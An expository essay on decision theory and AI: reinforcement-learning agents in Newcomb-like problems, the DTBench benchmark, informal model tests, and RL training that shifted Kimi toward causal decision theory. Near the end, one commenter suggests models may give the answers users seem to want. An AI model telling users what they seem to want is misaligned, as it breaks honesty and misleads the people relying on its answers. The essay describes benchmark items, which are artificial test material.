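Developers rarely program an AI to follow CDT or EDT. They train it, and if its choices fit a decision theory, that is usually a by-product. A common training method is reinforcement learning, in which the AI tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that earn high rewards.

### Learning by trial and error

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward depends on what the program does, not on what anyone expects it to do. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies cases where the reward also depends on the program's *policy*, the probabilities with which it chooses each action. In one example, a self-driving car that drives carefully on randomly chosen days has fewer accidents on those days, so careful driving looks best. But once other drivers know that all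 cars of this type are careful, they cut in front of them, and the cars lose time.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and a full opaque box holds 10. The predictor fills the opaque box with a probability equal to the program's own probability of one-boxing, p. The average rewards are

One-boxing: 10p

Two-boxing: 10p + 5

The policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

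The reward for two-boxing is 5 higher whatever p is, yet the best policy is to one-box every time. The programs in the study keep a running estimate of the reward for each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. When a program one-boxes 90% of the time, the average reward is 9 for one-boxing and 14 for two-boxing, so the program shifts towards two-boxing. By the time it always two-boxes, its overall average reward has fallen from 9.5 to 5.

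Bell and colleagues proved a theorem about such programs. If a program's estimates become accurate for any policy it settles on, and it ends up almost always choosing the action with the highest estimate, then it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is the best one given that policy. In this Newcomb problem, only two-boxing every time is ratifiable. A program that stopped exploring early could still get stuck on one-boxing, because it might never discover that two-boxing pays more.

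In a version of Death in Damascus where fleeing carries no penalty, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability one half. A program that always takes the option it currently rates highest, apart from occasional experiments, can't follow this policy, so it keeps switching between the cities and never settles.

These results depend on what the predictor responds to. Here it responds to p, so EDT would also recommend two-boxing to an agent that knew its own p. EDT likewise recommended breaking the agreement to the AI that knew it had a 0.9 chance of keeping it. If the predictor foresaw individual acts with 99% accuracy, one-boxing would pay more on average, and the same program would learn to one-box. Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for AI, because a program can choose pseudo-randomly while someone who has its code knows the probabilities.

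The theorem is therefore about actual choices and does not support CDT. The programs learn to two-box because of how they compare actions, and they get half the reward they could have had.

### Comparing policies instead of acts

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that one-boxes in a similar problem. *Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory for agents whose models of the world are too simple to include the truth. When such an agent has no basis for assigning probabilities to its hypotheses, it judges each option by the worst result that any of them allows.

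In their Newcomb problem, the transparent box holds $1 and a full opaque box holds $10. The agent chooses a probability p of one-boxing, and a predictor with accuracy α reads this policy and makes its forecast. The average reward is

10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p).

Raising p increases this when 10(2α − 1) is greater than 1, that is, when α is above 0.55. The formula for EDT's cut-off, (M + K)/(2M), gives the same figure. In simulations, the agent always one-boxed when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55 and two-boxed when it was below.

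The agent did not learn to do this, because the researchers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. It did better than Bell and colleagues' programs because it compared whole policies and accounted for how the predictor would react to each one. Its special treatment of uncertainty made no difference here.

Aryal and colleagues say that their agent picks the best action "for the correct reason", whereas an EDT agent picks it without understanding the causal structure. Newcomb's problem can't support this claim, because both agents choose the same act. A better test would be a case like the message about a scandal, where an EDT agent pays $100 million for no benefit. The simulation isn't evidence against CDT either, because the agent fixes its policy before the forecast, and CDT also recommends a policy of one-boxing at that stage.

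### A benchmark for decision theory

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released DTBench, a set of questions about decision theory for language models. According to the research group Epoch AI, it now has 537 multiple-choice questions about situations in which an agent's decisions are informative about how similar agents, such as copies of itself, behave. Of these, 407 test capability and have correct answers, such as what CDT recommends in a particular case. The other 130 are about the model's attitudes, such as whether it would take one box.

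Random guessing would get 40% of the capability questions right. In August 2026, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues reported in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% right, missing about eight. They regard this as close to the ceiling, so the capability questions no longer distinguish the best models well.

A model can correctly identify what CDT recommends and still disagree with it. In the original study, models that scored higher on the capability questions or on general tests were more likely to favour one-boxing and EDT's other answers. In later results from the same benchmark, the correlation between capability and favouring EDT was about 0.8 across all the models tested, 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's.

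Better understanding of the individual cases doesn't seem to fully explain why more capable models favour EDT more. The developers compared attitude and capability questions about the same scenario to check whether all models lean towards EDT equally, but weaker ones often fail to work out what it recommends. A model's overall capability still helped to predict its attitude after they accounted for how well it understood that scenario.

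Models learn from much of the same text, including a lot of online writing that favours one-boxing. The correlation would be some evidence against CDT if they had instead each reached their views independently, by reasoning better. The benchmark also rarely distinguishes EDT from functional decision theory (FDT), so it couldn't show which alternative to CDT is right.

Some of the attitude questions are also imperfect measures of attitude. A commenter on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a discussion of another Anthropic model, gives the example of a question about an AI assistant that a programmer asks to check some code. The assistant notices that the code will produce an agent whose behaviour fits CDT better than EDT, and the question is whether it must warn the programmer. Claude Opus 4.7 said "no" all four times, which the benchmark counts as the CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT could say the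 same. Questions like this make models seem less favourable to EDT than they are.

### One box, and smoke

Simpler tests put the famous problems to models directly. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, an informal test from June 2025, found that every model tested endorsed taking only one box. DeepSeek-R1's reason was that it is deterministic, so a predictor with a model of its reasoning would foresee what it does.

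In another informal test in early 2026, the tester gave Newcomb's problem to seven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. All seven chose one box. The tester then asked whether they would change their answer if the opaque box held $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. Only DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both boxes, though Gemini became much less confident.

The new payoffs make a large difference to EDT. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time,

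V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99

V(both boxes) = $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001 = $1,010.01

EDT now recommends two-boxing unless the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time, and so does FDT if the predictor's accuracy comes from modelling the agent's decision procedure. Grok 4 and DeepSeek both calculated this. DeepSeek switched to two boxes, but Grok kept to one even though two-boxing had the higher expected payoff in its own calculation. Claude also kept to one box because $1,001 is more than $1,000, but this justifies one-boxing only if the predictor is almost perfect. The models that didn't switch may have been following a rule like "one-box when the predictor is reliable", without working out how reliable it had to be.

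The same tester asked about the case in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Qwen3-Max declined to give a personal answer, and the other six models said they would smoke, although Kimi was not very confident. The simplest version of EDT recommends abstaining, and CDT recommends two-boxing, so neither fits both sets of answers. FDT recommends one-boxing and smoking, but EDT can too, if the tickle defence works for the smoker but not for a player in Newcomb's problem. A model could also have learned the most popular answer to each problem separately.

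Small differences in wording can also change a model's choice. Another tester found that Claude Fable two-boxed when asked in the ordinary way, but one-boxed when told to ignore what most philosophers think. The money in all these tests was imaginary, and none of the models stood to gain or lose anything.

### Training a model against its copies

A study published in August 2026, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, looked at whether training a model's choices would also change its stated views. The "RL" in the title is reinforcement learning, and Kimi K2.6 is a language model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a *twin prisoner's dilemma*, two copies of the same agent each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each copy's points depend on both decisions:

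| | Other copy cooperates | Other copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Defect | 2 | 0 |

CDT recommends defecting, which earns one point more than cooperating whatever the other copy does. EDT's recommendation depends on what the agent believes about itself. If the agent is sure that both copies will do the same thing, cooperating is worth 1 and defecting 0, so EDT recommends cooperating. If the agent instead thinks its chance of cooperating could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, the probability that its copy cooperates is 2/3 if the agent cooperates and 1/3 if the agent defects. Cooperating is then worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 and defecting 2 × 1/3 = 2/3, so EDT recommends defecting.

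The researchers wrote 32 versions of the game, about market stalls, mountaineers and other subjects, and avoided words such as "prisoner", "defect" and "decision theory". Kimi still recognised the game. At each step of training, it gave 16 responses to each prompt. The researchers scored each response by the average points it would earn against the other 15, then made responses that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

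This rewards defection. If Kimi cooperates 90% of the time, a cooperating response earns an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 points, and a defecting one earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Before training, Kimi reasoned in the market-stall game that its copy would make the same decision, and kept its price high. After 70 training steps, it reasoned that cutting the price earned more whatever the other stall did.

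With these payoffs, the average number of points equals the rate of cooperation, so Kimi's average score fell during training. One reader of the study took this to mean that the training method was badly broken. Others replied that standard methods do this because they improve a model's results against copies whose behaviour they treat as fixed. Bell and colleagues' theorem doesn't strictly cover Kimi's training, which adjusted the probabilities of its responses directly without estimating the value of each action, but the result is similar.

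More surprisingly, Kimi's opinions also changed. When asked 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, it named CDT 3.4 times as often as before training. On DTBench's 130 attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. The net change of 22 was about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT. Of the 24 questions, only 3 were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while 7 involved a predictor and 3 were abstract.

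The comparison is between Kimi before and after training. Kimi still got just under 90% of the capability questions right after training on strange games, which suggests the training didn't damage its reasoning in general. Random damage also wouldn't explain why nearly all the changes went in the same direction.

The change in Kimi's answers also depended on the question. Before training, it never called cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma irrational. Afterwards, it did so 18 times out of 20. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong, an online forum where most users favour one-boxing, recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it answered no all 20 times, both before and after training. Its reasoning seemed to lead it to agree with the forum.

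The study shows that rewarding a model's choices can change the theory it endorses. Kimi's endorsement changed without any new argument, which is a reason not to treat a model's endorsement as evidence that a theory is correct. It is also unclear how far the defections express CDT. In some of the games, a lone defector earned 10 points instead of 2. If both copies cooperate with probability p, each averages 9p − 8p² points, which is highest when p is 9/16. Even an agent that chose a single policy for both copies would therefore defect almost half the time.

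More capable models have moved away from CDT, which may seem odd if training against copies favours it. One of DTBench's developers suggested, in a comment on the study, that AI companies have not yet done much such training. They may also reward a group of copies for its total score, which would favour cooperation. Another commenter doubted that models' answers reveal their real preferences, because anyone who asks about FDT is probably sympathetic to it and models may give the answers that users seem to want. Others wanted a benchmark that records models' actual decisions. DTBench can't do this, and Kimi's training games cover only one kind of choice.

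### People who think an AI has predicted them

People's choices may also change when they believe that an AI has predicted them. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,305 participants. In the main task, one box held $1 and the other held either $3 or nothing. The researchers told some participants that an AI had predicted their choice and that the second box held $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take that box alone. They told others that a random device had determined whether the box was filled. They told everyone that the contents could no longer change, but didn't say how accurate the AI was.

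| Experiment | One-boxing without an AI prediction | One-boxing with an AI prediction |
|---|---|---|
| First, 200 people | 26% | 41% |
| Second, 601 people, no contact with the system beforehand | 15.3% | 45% |
| Second, after chatting with the AI or trying out the random device | 15.3% | 42% |
| Third, 303 people, imaginary scenarios | 10.6% | 26.7% |

People chose for real money in every experiment except the third. Some people gave up the dollar even when a random device had filled the box, perhaps because they misunderstood the task, so the AI's effect is the difference between the columns. Chatting with the AI first made no significant difference.

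The third experiment, from March 2026, asked what people would do in everyday situations. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer them a job, based on a prediction of whether they would go to interviews elsewhere. They must then choose whether to accept another interview. When a human expert made the prediction, 36.6% chose the equivalent of one box. This was a larger effect than when an AI made it, so the effect isn't limited to predictions by machines.

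Naito and Shirado conclude that the AI's prediction led people to reason more like followers of EDT, but their own figures make this less certain. With $3 and $1 at stake, EDT recommends one-boxing only if the predictor is right more than two-thirds of the time. In the second experiment, participants in the AI groups thought on average that the AI would match their choice about 62% or 63% of the time. At 62%, the expected payoff is $1.86 for one-boxing and $2.14 for two-boxing. Some participants must have given higher estimates than the average, but one-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates. The researchers suggest that one-boxers also tend to act as they expect themselves to. One-boxing wasn't associated with beliefs about free will or determinism, though people who took more risks or knew more about AI did it more often.

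The AI never predicted anything. In the first experiment, the researchers programmed it to forecast one-boxing for everyone, so everyone in the AI group had a full box. One-boxers left with $3 and two-boxers with $4. One-boxers usually end up richer in Newcomb's problem, but these didn't because the forecast wasn't linked to their choice. The results show that many people will one-box without evidence that the predictor is any good, but they can't show whether one-boxing is rational when the predictor is good.

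In the fourth experiment, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result after each one. The AI always forecast one-boxing for half of them and two-boxing for the other half. One-boxing stayed about as common in the first group but fell to 30.6% by the last round in the second. Across both groups, the accuracy of the forecasts rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the AI's method never changed. Naito and Shirado compare this to a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler explanation is that people in the second group found the $3 box empty every time and learned to take the dollar.
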